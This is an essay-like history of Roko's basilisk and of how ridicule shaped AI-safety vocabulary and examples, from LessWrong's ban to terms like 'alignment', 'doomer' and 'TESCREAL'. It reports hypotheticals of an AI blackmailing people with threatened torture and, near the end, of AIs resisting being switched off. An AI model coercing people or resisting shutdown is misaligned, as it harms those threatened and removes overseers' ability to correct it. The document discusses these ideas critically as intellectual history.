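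Yudkowsky made this argument in his first angry reply to Roko, though he admitted that nobody had proved it formally. His own theory was still unfinished. In 2014 he added that the AI would do better to bluff, letting people expect punishment and then not carrying it out. The threat works only on someone who understands the AI's reasoning well enough to rule out a bluff, and he thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

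One can also just as easily imagine an AI that tortures everyone who *did* help. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward and punishment are so great. They point out that a different god might punish anyone who believed for that reason. In 2020 Roko himself agreed that this objection defeats the basilisk.

### The deletion and the ban

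Yudkowsky replied by calling Roko an idiot and warning readers, in capitals, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. About four hours after the post went up, he removed it and the whole discussion. He wrote in a notice that it had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

Anyone who saw this could reasonably conclude that he believed the argument, but he later denied it. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake". By his account, he never thought that Roko's version would work but feared that somebody might find a variant that did. He thought the probability of harm didn't matter because nobody gained anything by reading about it. This explanation came four years later and was convenient for him, but his 2010 comment partly supports it. In that comment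 he told readers to ignore acausal blackmail and doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk, although he also called the idea "a genuinely dangerous thought".

Yudkowsky's reasoning works only if suppressing an idea does no harm. A small chance of a terrible outcome can justify a precaution, as Price argued about AI risk in general, but the harm done by the precaution must also be weighed. In this case, it was considerable. Moderators went through old threads, leaving pages of "comment deleted". Much of what they removed was arguments *against* the basilisk, so frightened readers lost the reassurance they needed. One user threatened to email right-wing bloggers whenever he saw a post censored, hoping to provoke harmful regulation and so make a catastrophe slightly more likely, but Yudkowsky didn't give in.

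LessWrong's users also argued about how far to trust Yudkowsky. One proposed that people who respected his judgement on other subjects should defer to him on this one. Another answered with a list of eminent scientists who held strange beliefs, including Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS. A third told Yudkowsky that the censorship "makes the field look like a joke" and would make it harder to interest scholars outside the institute. This civil criticism from inside the community accurately predicted the later trouble, but it did not get the ban lifted.

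Roko left the site and deleted everything he had written there. A few months later he came back briefly to say he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the basilisk.

### RationalWiki and *Slate*

Within months, an anonymous editor added a paragraph to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the site's leaders had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that", the editor wrote, apparently on no evidence except Yudkowsky's reaction. LessWrong's users could not easily correct this because they could not discuss the subject on their own site.

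Frightened LessWrong readers then began emailing the editors of RationalWiki, a site known for sarcasm, for help. The editors give this as their reason for writing *Roko's basilisk*, which includes a sympathetic section for worried readers. The section suggests talking to a therapist or to friends who don't read LessWrong. It also explains why blackmail fails against someone who ignores it, and how many separate claims must all be true for the basilisk to work. LessWrong was deleting arguments of this kind.

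About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky joined an uncensored discussion on Reddit. He gave his critics more to laugh at by trying to rename the idea "the Babyfucker" and by withholding his full reasons for rejecting it, in case they helped someone repair it.

People were already joking about Roko's basilisk when journalists found the story. In *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, a June 2014 discussion on the community site MetaFilter, one user said that LessWrong's members seemed to think they were living in a Greg Egan novel. Another accused them of worshipping Yudkowsky, his Harry Potter story and all-powerful AIs.

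A month later David Auerbach, a technology columnist, wrote about the basilisk for the online magazine *Slate*, which called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The article opens with a warning that reading it may lead to an eternity of torment. Auerbach compared the basilisk to Slender Man, an internet ghost story, and to the cursed videotape in the film *The Ring*. He described the AI as "evil, godlike", although Roko's was benevolent. He also repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism", which made a joke of people who were distressed.

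Auerbach explained Newcomb's problem at some length, and he understood that Yudkowsky had censored the idea because he considered it dangerous to think about, whether or not the AI would ever exist. Although Auerbach finished with a mock plea to "Almighty Eliezer" not to torture him, his serious complaint was that combining "messianic ambitions", a belief in one's own infallibility and a lot of money from rich technologists would end badly.

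Later that year the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk in a caption. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, LessWrong's thread about the cartoon, a user noticed that RationalWiki's page was Google's top result and suggested a page explaining "what we, you know, actually think". LessWrong published one in October 2015 and lifted the ban. Polite objections from its own members in 2010 had achieved neither, so outside attention, much of it mocking, was probably the reason.

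### Songs, sitcoms and a celebrity romance

The basilisk soon spread beyond LessWrong. In 2015 the musician Grimes made a music video with a character called Rococo Basilisk, who was doomed to eternal torture by an AI but was also a little like Marie Antoinette. In 2018 Elon Musk thought of the same pun, found that Grimes had already used it and wrote to her, and they became a couple. Articles such as The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* then explained the idea to readers interested in the couple. The same year, a character in the TV comedy *Silicon Valley* decided to help build an AI in case it later punished people who hadn't. An episode of the TV drama *Black Mirror* referred to the basilisk in 2025.

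The story spreads easily because telling it is part of the joke. Anyone who hears about the basilisk supposedly comes under its threat, so the teller gets to play a small prank. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, a science writer tells readers that learning of the idea has increased their chances of eternal punishment, and the next heading is "You can't unsee this blog post". The story is also familiar, since replacing "AI" with "God" makes it close to a sermon about hell. That made it convenient for anyone who already thought of AI safety as a religion.

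Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) called the basilisk "basically a meme used to mock LW" (LessWrong), but said it wasn't clear how seriously anyone had taken it. One LessWrong user reported that a friend had called everyone on the site an idiot because of the "basilisk thing", apparently after reading about it on Wikipedia.

### How one person's nightmares became several breakdowns

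The story grew as it passed from writer to writer, most clearly in its claims about the harm the post did to readers.

| Date | Who | Account of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | Roko | One person at the Singularity Institute had worried about the idea and had "terrible nightmares". |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky | The post had done "actual psychological damage" to some readers. |
| 2012 | *New York Observer* | According to rumour, a reader had a nervous breakdown. |
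| July 2014 | Auerbach | Yudkowsky had said that Roko gave several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. |
| Early 2020s | Wikipedia | Yudkowsky had stated that the post caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. |

The person who had the nightmares later explained in a private message, which another LessWrong user published, that the worry was about acausal blackmail in general, had started before Roko's post, had faded over the years, and had never amounted to a breakdown. Journalists exaggerated the story further, but Yudkowsky had exaggerated it first by describing one anxious colleague as "some readers". Critics still repeat the exaggerated version. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post from July 2026, quotes the critic Carl Brown repeating *Slate*'s sentence about Yudkowsky and offering the basilisk as an example of the "kind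 of crazy" behind talk of superintelligence.

The deletion also left critics to preserve Roko's post. When the anthropologist Beth Singler wrote *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article about the basilisk as a kind of religion, she had to cite RationalWiki's copy of the post because LessWrong no longer had one. Her other sources included *Slate* and the page LessWrong finally published in 2015.

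### The dispute over David Gerard

Much of RationalWiki's material on the basilisk comes from David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator since 2004. In Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Elizabeth Sandifer, a writer and friend of his, calls him the primary author of RationalWiki's basilisk article.

The fullest account of Gerard's part in the story is hostile. In *Reliable Sources* (2024), the blogger TracingWoodgrains accuses Gerard of using Wikipedia's rules to pursue a grudge against the rationalist community. TracingWoodgrains tells readers that he has strong opinions about the matter and is "not a disinterested observer". When he asked for comment, Gerard replied that he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time" and pointed him to the public records.

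Those records show that Gerard began as a friendly critic. He joined LessWrong in October 2010, posted more than three thousand comments and praised its users' intelligence. He disliked the site's jargon and its tolerance of discussions about race and IQ. He soon called the basilisk "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong". According to TracingWoodgrains, his attitude soured from 2013, and he returned to RationalWiki's basilisk article hundreds of times.

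Another administrator added the basilisk to Wikipedia's article on LessWrong the day after *Slate* published its piece. Gerard made his first small changes to that section a day later and eventually became the article's most frequent editor. TracingWoodgrains says Gerard expanded the section on the basilisk, tied the site to the neoreactionary movement and cut favourable material. In 2018, for example, he removed news of LessWrong's redesign because no source that Wikipedia considers reliable had covered it. Gerard defended such edits by citing Wikipedia's rules. When he deleted a block of praise, he wrote that an article "should not read like publicity material". He also argued that if reliable sources hadn't mentioned something, "the real world didn't care".

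The most serious accusation is that Gerard helped create the sources he then relied on. He spent months helping Sandifer with her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, and later cited an essay about the book, by someone they both knew, as evidence that LessWrong had ties to neoreaction. In 2019 another Wikipedia editor complained that the LessWrong article's sources had taken this claim from RationalWiki or from older versions of that article. Gerard asked for proof, and the section stayed. TracingWoodgrains suspects that a German newspaper also got the claim from Gerard's writing, but he calls this a guess, and the newspaper had kept no notes. One reader replied that TracingWoodgrains had himself understated the ties between rationalists and neoreactionaries.

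In 2021 Wikipedia's editors voted to ban Gerard from editing about Scott Alexander. Gerard had sent material about Alexander to a *New York Times* reporter while editing Alexander's Wikipedia article. He denied any conflict of interest and asked his accusers to show one in his edits.

This is a fair reason to doubt Gerard's neutrality, but it doesn't make him the cause of the basilisk's fame. He wasn't yet a member of LessWrong when Yudkowsky deleted the post, and someone else added the story to Wikipedia. Auerbach quoted Yudkowsky's and Roko's own words, which already sounded bizarre. Gerard's persistence probably kept the basilisk prominent for longer.

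### What the mockers got right and wrong

People who mocked a forum devoted to rational discussion for banning a discussion were right about the moderation. Yudkowsky made a bad decision in anger, his authority on the site kept the ban in place for years, and the attempt at secrecy drew attention to the idea.

They were wrong to say that LessWrong's users generally accepted the argument. The original commenters mostly rejected it, though a few complained that reading it had put them in danger. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former users, 1,606 people answered a question about whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious. Of these, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. The survey may undercount anxiety, because respondents chose to take part and some of the most upset people may have left by then. But people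 can feel anxious about an argument they don't believe, so those who said yes didn't necessarily accept it.

A few people did take such ideas seriously. Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's former advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that it was foolish not to. In 2025 the *New York Times* quoted the blog of Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a small group that had broken away from the rationalists. LaSota described coming to believe that hostile AIs would inflict endless torture as a punishment for trying to save the world. This differs from Roko's argument, but it shows that this kind of reasoning could badly frighten a vulnerable reader.

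Many retellings also reversed Roko's purpose. RationalWiki's editors introduced the basilisk as an argument for funding AI research, and *Business Insider* concluded that people had better help the robots. But Roko thought the danger of punishment was a reason to *change* Yudkowsky's design. When another user objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. His lottery scheme did involve giving money to the cause, which helps explain the confusion. Still, accusing an organisation of extorting donations with threats of hell is much more serious than saying that someone once posted a bad argument on its forum.

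### Handling information hazards afterwards

The basilisk became AI safety's standard example of how not to handle an information hazard. LessWrong's users mostly concluded that visible censorship is risky because it draws attention to what is being censored. This is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", similarly advised in his paper on the subject that the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist. LessWrong now allows discussion of the basilisk, though its moderators can still remove poor threads.

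Yudkowsky regretted shouting, but in 2014 he still held that experts should never discuss information hazards in public, even to explain why a particular one fails. That rule would have left the people who wrote to RationalWiki with no answer. In 2018 MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, decided to keep its new research private by default. It announced the policy openly and withheld results before publication, which avoids the spectacle of deleting them later. But MIRI said it was concerned that its findings might speed up the development of dangerous AI, so little of the change can be attributed to the basilisk.

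The episode is also a poor guide to how often secrecy fails, because people rarely hear about the ideas that moderators suppress successfully. As an example, one LessWrong user said that a program on a large Reddit technology forum deleted every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. If Yudkowsky had quietly taken down Roko's post and written to him in private, most people would probably never have heard of it.

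## Did ridicule change the names the field uses?

People who worry about catastrophe from AI have renamed their subject several times. They have called it friendly AI, AI safety, AI alignment, AI existential safety and, half-jokingly, AI notkilleveryoneism, and some institutions now prefer AI security. They adopted the earlier names partly to sound less strange, and several of the later ones to recover a meaning that the respectable names had lost. Their opponents have added the labels "doomer", "decel" and "TESCREAL".

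A yearly count of these words in papers and forum posts would help show when each became the most common. People who argue about the names mostly cite first uses and their own memories, which are better evidence of who introduced a word than of why others adopted it.

### "Phyg"

Fear of looking bad clearly produced one word, though a trivial one. In about 2012, LessWrong users adopted "phyg" as code for "cult". According to the LessWrong wiki's *Phyg*, they feared that discussing cults would raise the site's ranking in Google's results for the word. They had been discussing cults partly because some of them wondered whether they were in one, given their enthusiasm and Yudkowsky's charisma.

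Google suggested "cult" to people who searched for the site, but mockers may not have caused this. As one member pointed out, cautious people check whether a group can be trusted by searching for its name plus "scam", and Google then suggests that search to everyone else. Members who clicked on the "cult" suggestion out of curiosity reinforced it.

One forum user found the code embarrassing and expected outsiders to mock it. Another argued that hiding a keyword from a search engine was deceptive, and that people expected deception from cults. A critic who had written large parts of RationalWiki's article on LessWrong thought that some essays on the site did more harm to its image than any search result. A programmer had emailed him in alarm about one such essay, in which a LessWrong user described how saboteurs could cripple computer-chip manufacture to hold back dangerous AI. The critic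 had assured the programmer that the essayist planned no such thing.

Other members suggested rewriting the site's introductory page for newcomers, which said that some people considered Yudkowsky's Sequences the most important work they had ever read. Rewriting it would at least have changed something that made people suspicious.

### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term from the early 2000s, when the Singularity Institute hoped to build such a machine itself. "AI safety" has a more academic origin. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* credits Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist there, with having "literally coined" it. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025), which announces a prize for him, traces it to a paper he gave in 2011. Both institutions had reason to overstate his role, and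 others could easily have combined two such ordinary words earlier. The paper's title, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", suggests that he wanted researchers to treat the subject as engineering instead of moral philosophy.

MIRI was using the same language by August 2014. In a post about the groundwork for "AI safety engineering", MIRI (2014) quoted a 2010 US Air Force report, which found that militaries could build highly autonomous systems but lacked the methods to check them well enough to certify them for use. MIRI argued that an AI acting on its own in any domain would be even harder to check. This made its concern sound like an extension of a problem aircraft engineers already had.

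In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* (2026), David Krueger says that the field adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 in "an effort to legitimize AI x-safety" by broadening it to cover such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. *A note on terminology*, an earlier LessWrong post, also calls the name a bid for mainstream acceptance, but its wording is so close to Krueger's that it adds little independent support.

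Krueger is well placed to know, having worked on existential risk for years and been a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute. But this is his own view of other people's motives, given about a decade later. Researchers could also want legitimacy for reasons unrelated to ridicule. A young researcher in 2015 needed problems she could test on existing systems and publish, and such problems fit under a name that also covered self-driving cars.

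Krueger thinks the broader name was partly successful but stopped identifying the people who had adopted it. Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. People tried to distinguish the two by speaking of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. Krueger disliked these terms because they implied that the existential danger was far away.

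The word "safety" may have broadened without anyone planning it. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) apply the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 theory that words for harm tend to expand in meaning. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones, but came to include milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work. In traditional safety engineering, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI researchers have stretched this definition to cover social injustice, damage to wellbeing and human extinction, mainly because AI systems can cause kinds of harm that older machines could not.

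Krueger thinks that self-driving cars diluted a word that meant preventing extinction, but in Fearnley and Habli's history, a safety engineer would see extinction as the later use of the word. Fearnley and Habli compare definitions and don't investigate anyone's motives, so their explanation and Krueger's can both be true. But theirs implies that "AI safety" would probably have become a vague term even if nobody had laughed at the field.

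### "AI alignment"

The other respectable name, "AI alignment", came from a phrase by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. The LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers “AI alignment” to “AI safety”?* traces how the name spread.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Russell writes of "the value alignment problem". |
| 2015 | Yudkowsky adopts "AI alignment", after Rob Bensinger of MIRI has picked up Russell's phrase. |
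| 2016–18 | The researcher Paul Christiano renames his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment*. He dates his own change of terms to 2017. |
| April 2018 | Rohin Shah uses the term in the first issue of his newsletter on the subject. |
| July 2018 | The Alignment Forum opens. |
| April 2020 | Wikipedia's editors replace "motivation control" with "alignment". |
| October 2020 | Brian Christian publishes *The Alignment Problem*. |

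In a later LessWrong post, someone with an inside view of MIRI's decision wrote that MIRI had wanted to replace "friendly AI" with a term that "sounded more neutral". This is good evidence that image mattered, especially since the writer added that the need to "sell" AI risk had since diminished. But the writer also gave a technical reason, which was that "friendly" made people think the whole problem was giving an AI good values, when MIRI also meant things like limiting what the AI could do.

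Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky explained his ideas, gave more reasons of this kind. The rival name "control problem" suggested that engineers would have to fight a machine that was already heading the wrong way. "AI safety" sounded like an optional extra, whereas nobody has a theory of bridge safety separate from the theory of how to build bridges. "Safety" was also imprecise. *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?* points out that people can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world, and that the hard part is building one that is both safe and powerful enough to matter.

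People who only wanted to escape ridicule would probably not have chosen "alignment". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger recalls that when the term was new, many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about a machine having goals or intentions. They changed their minds because of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so a user could get it to translate a list of fruit by starting the list cleverly, but it did not follow instructions. Teaching it to do so was a separate job from making it more capable. Researchers needed a word for that job and used the existing term "alignment", which became respectable because companies had a product to fix.

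As "alignment" caught on, its meaning also blurred, and AI companies began to use it for getting a chatbot to do what its users want. Christiano complained that Arbital had defined the term too broadly from the start, as research on making advanced AI produce good outcomes, since nearly everyone who works on AI thinks their work does that. *A note on terminology* adds that machine learning researchers find it "annoying and ridiculous" when the field's members act as if nobody else cared whether AI systems work as intended. The field had chosen the name partly to sound neutral, but it gave critics something new to object to.

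The stigma seems to have stayed with "safety". A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite, because "alignment" was then more closely tied to extinction. This is only one remark by an unnamed person, but it fits a pattern called the euphemism treadmill, in which a polite new word gradually picks up the bad associations of the word it replaced.

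### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

In 2017 a contributor to the EA Forum proposed saying "AI accidents" in many places where people said "AI risk", to avoid dismissal. The new term meant unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It covered a self-driving car's crash, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner, and a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal.

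The contributor argued that "AI risk" makes newcomers think of the most dramatic example, a malicious robot, and dismiss the subject as science fiction. "Accident" implies that nobody meant any harm. It also lets a speaker start with a real event, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and work up to larger disasters in believable steps. Sceptics and worriers could then agree about small accidents and disagree only about how large an accident could get. The contributor thought this would be most useful in governments and other hierarchical organisations, where an official who brings up human extinction risks being laughed at by superiors. If the topic already included large accidents, anyone who wanted to leave them out would have to argue for doing so.

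A public policy student replied that mentioning AI risks usually drew "a funny look", and promised to try the new phrase on classmates. Others were less keen. One warned, "You'll get fewer funny looks, but only by conflating and muddling the issues." This commenter argued that AI researchers might agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of car crashes, and advocates would then claim their support for something different. Another recalled that when money became available for nanotechnology in the 2000s, chemists relabelled ordinary chemistry to get it. A third thought that "accident" suggests a single mishap in a system that otherwise works, whereas the worry is about a system that does harm *by* working as designed. Someone also asked whether the new phrase would simply take on the old one's bad associations.

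The field did not adopt the name, although some funders and researchers use "accident" for one category of risk, with deliberate misuse as another. The written record of the motive shows that by 2017 at least some people in AI safety were openly choosing words to avoid ridicule, and that their colleagues were openly objecting that the drawbacks were too great.

### Names chosen to resist dilution

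People who wanted the original meaning of "AI safety" back began using "AI existential safety". Krueger says they popularised it to fight the dilution of "AI safety", and he and Critch had put "human existential safety" in the title of *ARCHES* in 2020. In the discussion *Don’t call it AI alignment*, Bensinger recommended the similar "AGI existential safety" as the least ambiguous popular option (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Scholars have used the name too, as in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline: A History of AI Existential Safety*.

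People tend to shorten the term to "AI safety", which brings back the confusion. It is also less literal than it sounds, because "existential" covers more than extinction. But nobody would choose this name to avoid ridicule, since it includes the most mocked part of the subject.

Yudkowsky promoted the term "AI notkilleveryoneism" in the early 2020s because he thought that "AI safety" had come to mean topics that were easy to publish, fund and relate to. The new word was deliberately ugly and hard to misunderstand, and no company would want to use it in marketing. Some sympathisers objected that it was too specific, because it misstates the view of someone who thinks AI might kill a great many people but probably not literally everyone. The word survives mainly in jokes, such as one LessWrong user's suggestion to rename the Alignment Forum the "Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism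 Forum".

People could use such a name more comfortably once the subject was in the news. Worley noted in a short blog post from May 2023, *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, that it was "suddenly okay to talk about" the danger. He credited an open letter from two months earlier that had called for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky's reply that a pause wasn't enough. Worley's relief suggests he had felt some pressure to keep quiet, though one post can't show how many others had.

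The field has also kept words that its own members consider silly. One is "foom", which imitates the sound of something taking off and refers to an AI rapidly improving itself until it far surpasses people. Robin Hanson used it in a blog post in November 2008. *Anti-FOOM (stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing)*, an EA Forum post, pleads with people to drop the word, but people in AI safety still use it. One reply to the post pointed out that "woke" is also a slightly silly name, and that activists who oppose what it stands for had still used it to build an international coalition.

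### "AI security"

Politicians had more to do with the latest change. In February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Krueger says the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He adds that safety researchers had made this easier, because much of the early work on language models' behavior tried to reduce racial and gender bias.

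Political power explains this change of name much better than ridicule does. Vance's remark about "hand-wringing" was contemptuous, but a vice-president has power that someone joking on a forum lacks. An official who keeps an unwelcome word in an agency's name may lose budgets or allies. The British government had probably prepared its announcement before Vance spoke, and it had its own interest in attracting AI companies. The new name also changes the emphasis, because "security" usually means protection against people who intend harm, so it suits hackers and bioterrorists better than a machine that its makers fail to control.

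### "Doomer"

"Doomer" was internet slang for someone gloomy about the future before people applied it to AI, and no one can be reliably credited with doing so first. The AI usage spread on Twitter in the early 2020s. The field had helped by coining the slang "P(doom)" for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.

In 2023 a LessWrong user called Ruby argued against the word "Doomer", mainly out of worry that it turns an opinion into an identity. People who think the evidence points to disaster become Doomers and others become non-Doomers. Ruby thought that everybody would then discuss people instead of evidence, because "it's much easier to dismiss people than arguments", and that changing their minds would mean leaving their friends. Ruby admitted looking surprised when someone's P(doom) was not what Ruby expected, which put pressure on people to conform.

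Ruby also objected that outsiders had chosen the label, that they often used it as an insult, and that it recalled "OK boomer", a phrase for brushing off the old. It was ambiguous as well. Ruby asked a few people at a party what it meant and heard three different answers:

- someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 80% or higher
- anyone who thinks the danger worth worrying about, even at 5%
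- a member of the group of pessimists around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky and Soares

Two people can discuss "doomers" without noticing that they mean different groups, as a few guests at one party showed. Someone who refutes Yudkowsky's near-certainty, for example, may believe he has refuted a colleague who puts the risk at one in twenty. These few guests can't show which meaning is most common.

Ruby preferred descriptions such as "people who assign 80+% to doom", or "AI pessimist" and "AI concerned" when a short label was necessary. Readers soon objected that "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who expect AI to do a lot of harm but are scathing about predictions of extinction. One reader used "doomer" for a cluster of beliefs, including a sudden takeoff and AIs that act as highly rational agents, but eventually agreed that "MIRI-style pessimist" would work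 instead. Others doubted that the choice of words would matter, because social media would divide people into tribes anyway.

A critic of the movement gave the best defence of using a rude name for it. The movement spent tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so people were bound to talk about it and needed a name for it. Yudkowsky had told them that "AI safety" now meant other people, and hardly anyone had adopted "notkilleveryoneism". Left to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, the critic wrote, "I'll pick rude", and promised to switch as soon as the movement agreed on a name for itself.

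This reply works because the field had spent years changing its names, partly to gain respectability and partly to escape the effects of earlier changes. It doesn't answer Ruby's point about ambiguity, since a word with three meanings isn't accurate either. Most people called "doomers" have never adopted the word, though some use it to mock themselves or to save space. In 2023, employees of AI safety organisations in Berkeley were also using it as an ordinary description of colleagues with certain views. "Rats", for rationalists, may have begun as an insult and is now mostly harmless, and Ruby thought "doomer" might change in the same way.

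### "E/acc" and "decel"

A few friends on Twitter made up "e/acc" on 31 May 2022. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces the posts, in which one friend announces that he has "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and another supplies the name. The name parodies effective altruism and borrows from accelerationism, an older set of ideas about speeding up capitalism and technology that draws on the philosopher Nick Land. The next day a third friend, posting under a parody of Jeff Bezos's name, described the movement as what happens when machine learning engineers have had enough of would-be gatekeepers. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist.

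The parody was funny, but it also gave people who wanted faster AI a group to join. Venture capitalists and founders added "e/acc" to their online names, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among those the movement attracted. The article also describes the movement as clearer about its enemies, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, than about its aims.

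People who worried about AI then borrowed the format. In March 2023 Grimes suggested "a/acc", for aligned acceleration, in a post that more than four thousand people liked. Later that year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", which would speed up defensive technologies in particular. By then there were so many variants that one Twitter user called them "pronouns for tech people", Studio Dirt reported. Some sympathisers of effective altruism learned to present caution as a kind of acceleration, but the parody did not lead effective altruists to rename themselves.

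Accelerationists called their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The ending recalls "incel", slang for a resentful man who can't find a sexual partner, and Studio Dirt also recorded the more obvious insult "safetycels". Like "doomer", "decel" has no known inventor. Its targets had little reason to adopt it, and it was soon used outside AI safety. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied it to Donald Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported. Because the word can describe both Yudkowsky and Trump, it means little more than someone who is in the way.

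### "TESCREAL"

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru introduced TESCREAL, the most elaborate of the opponents' names. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early libertarian form of transhumanism, singularitarians expect superintelligent AI to transform the world, cosmists want minds to spread through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres claims to have coined the term in late 2022, during a collaboration that Gebru had started. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page by Gebru's research institute, credits both of them and dates the term to 2023. It spread through a magazine article by Torres and a widely shared talk by Gebru, and they published their scholarly paper about two years after the date Torres gives.

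Torres defends "TESCREAL" as a term of intellectual history. The seven movements it names shared members, money and offices. For example, Yudkowsky was an extropian before he founded the rationalist community, and the summit he started with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel helped the AI company DeepMind get its first funding. Torres argues that people who want to pause AI and people who want to race ahead disagree only about the route to the same future, in which superhuman minds colonise the stars.

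Readers on LessWrong asked why Torres didn't simply say "posthumanists", which some of these people call themselves. Torres answered that academics already use that word for something else. The angrier objection was that the acronym TESCREAL is an insult disguised as scholarship. Torres grants that calling it a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", because the two authors meant it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. But Torres adds that people who dislike being called TESCREALists are still TESCREALists, and one reader replied that anybody could say that about any slur.

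Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It reflects real connections, but a shared history is weak evidence of what someone believes now. The label also groups people who are trying to stop the development of superintelligence with people who are trying to build it, even though that difference matters most for anyone deciding what to do about AI. Torres's claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist also looks too strong. One LessWrong reader guessed that 5–10% of adults there are, though neither Torres nor the reader had a survey.

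Most of the people labeled "TESCREAL" reject the name. A few have made a joke of it, including a group on Twitter that calls itself "LGBTESCREAL".

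## Did ridicule change the examples researchers use?

Most people first meet the case for AI risk through an example. Four have come up often: the killer robot of the *Terminator* films, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, microscopic robots made of diamond, and overpopulation on Mars. Journalists chose the Terminator, people in AI safety chose paperclips and nanotechnology, and a critic chose Mars. Ridicule mostly affected which comparisons the field was willing to accept. Researchers chose new examples for other reasons, mainly because they wanted problems they could test.

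### The Terminator

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and sends a cyborg back in time to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. Journalists used the film to illustrate almost any story about dangerous AI. One LessWrong reader went through 16 news stories about the Cambridge centre that Price helped found. Eight had a picture from the films and eleven mentioned them in the text. Only *New Scientist* had neither a Terminator picture nor any reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

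Stuart Russell told the journalist Fortson that he won't give an interview until the outlet agrees not to "put a Terminator on it". In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Researcher*, a reporter introduced one of Russell's warnings by mentioning a new Terminator film and announcing that robot overlords were coming to enslave us, "Or at least, enfeeble us." Russell himself helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny armed drones hunt down students and politicians.

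People in AI safety responded by distancing themselves from *The Terminator*. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who takes AI risk seriously, said on a 2021 podcast that stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" had damaged the work, because people who think of them conclude that the subject is ridiculous. In 2018, Yudkowsky had complained about journalists who put the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible expected computers to start hating people for no reason.

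In 2022 a blogger called skluug pointed out that Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, doesn't hate people either. In the first film it decides that all humans are a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to unplug it. Yudkowsky's argument is much the same: an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. skluug guessed that people reject the comparison with *Terminator* because the film seems silly and they don't want AI risk to seem silly too. skluug called this dishonest and short-sighted, because a listener who hears "it's not like *Terminator*" and then a description of machines killing everyone will wonder what the speaker is hiding.

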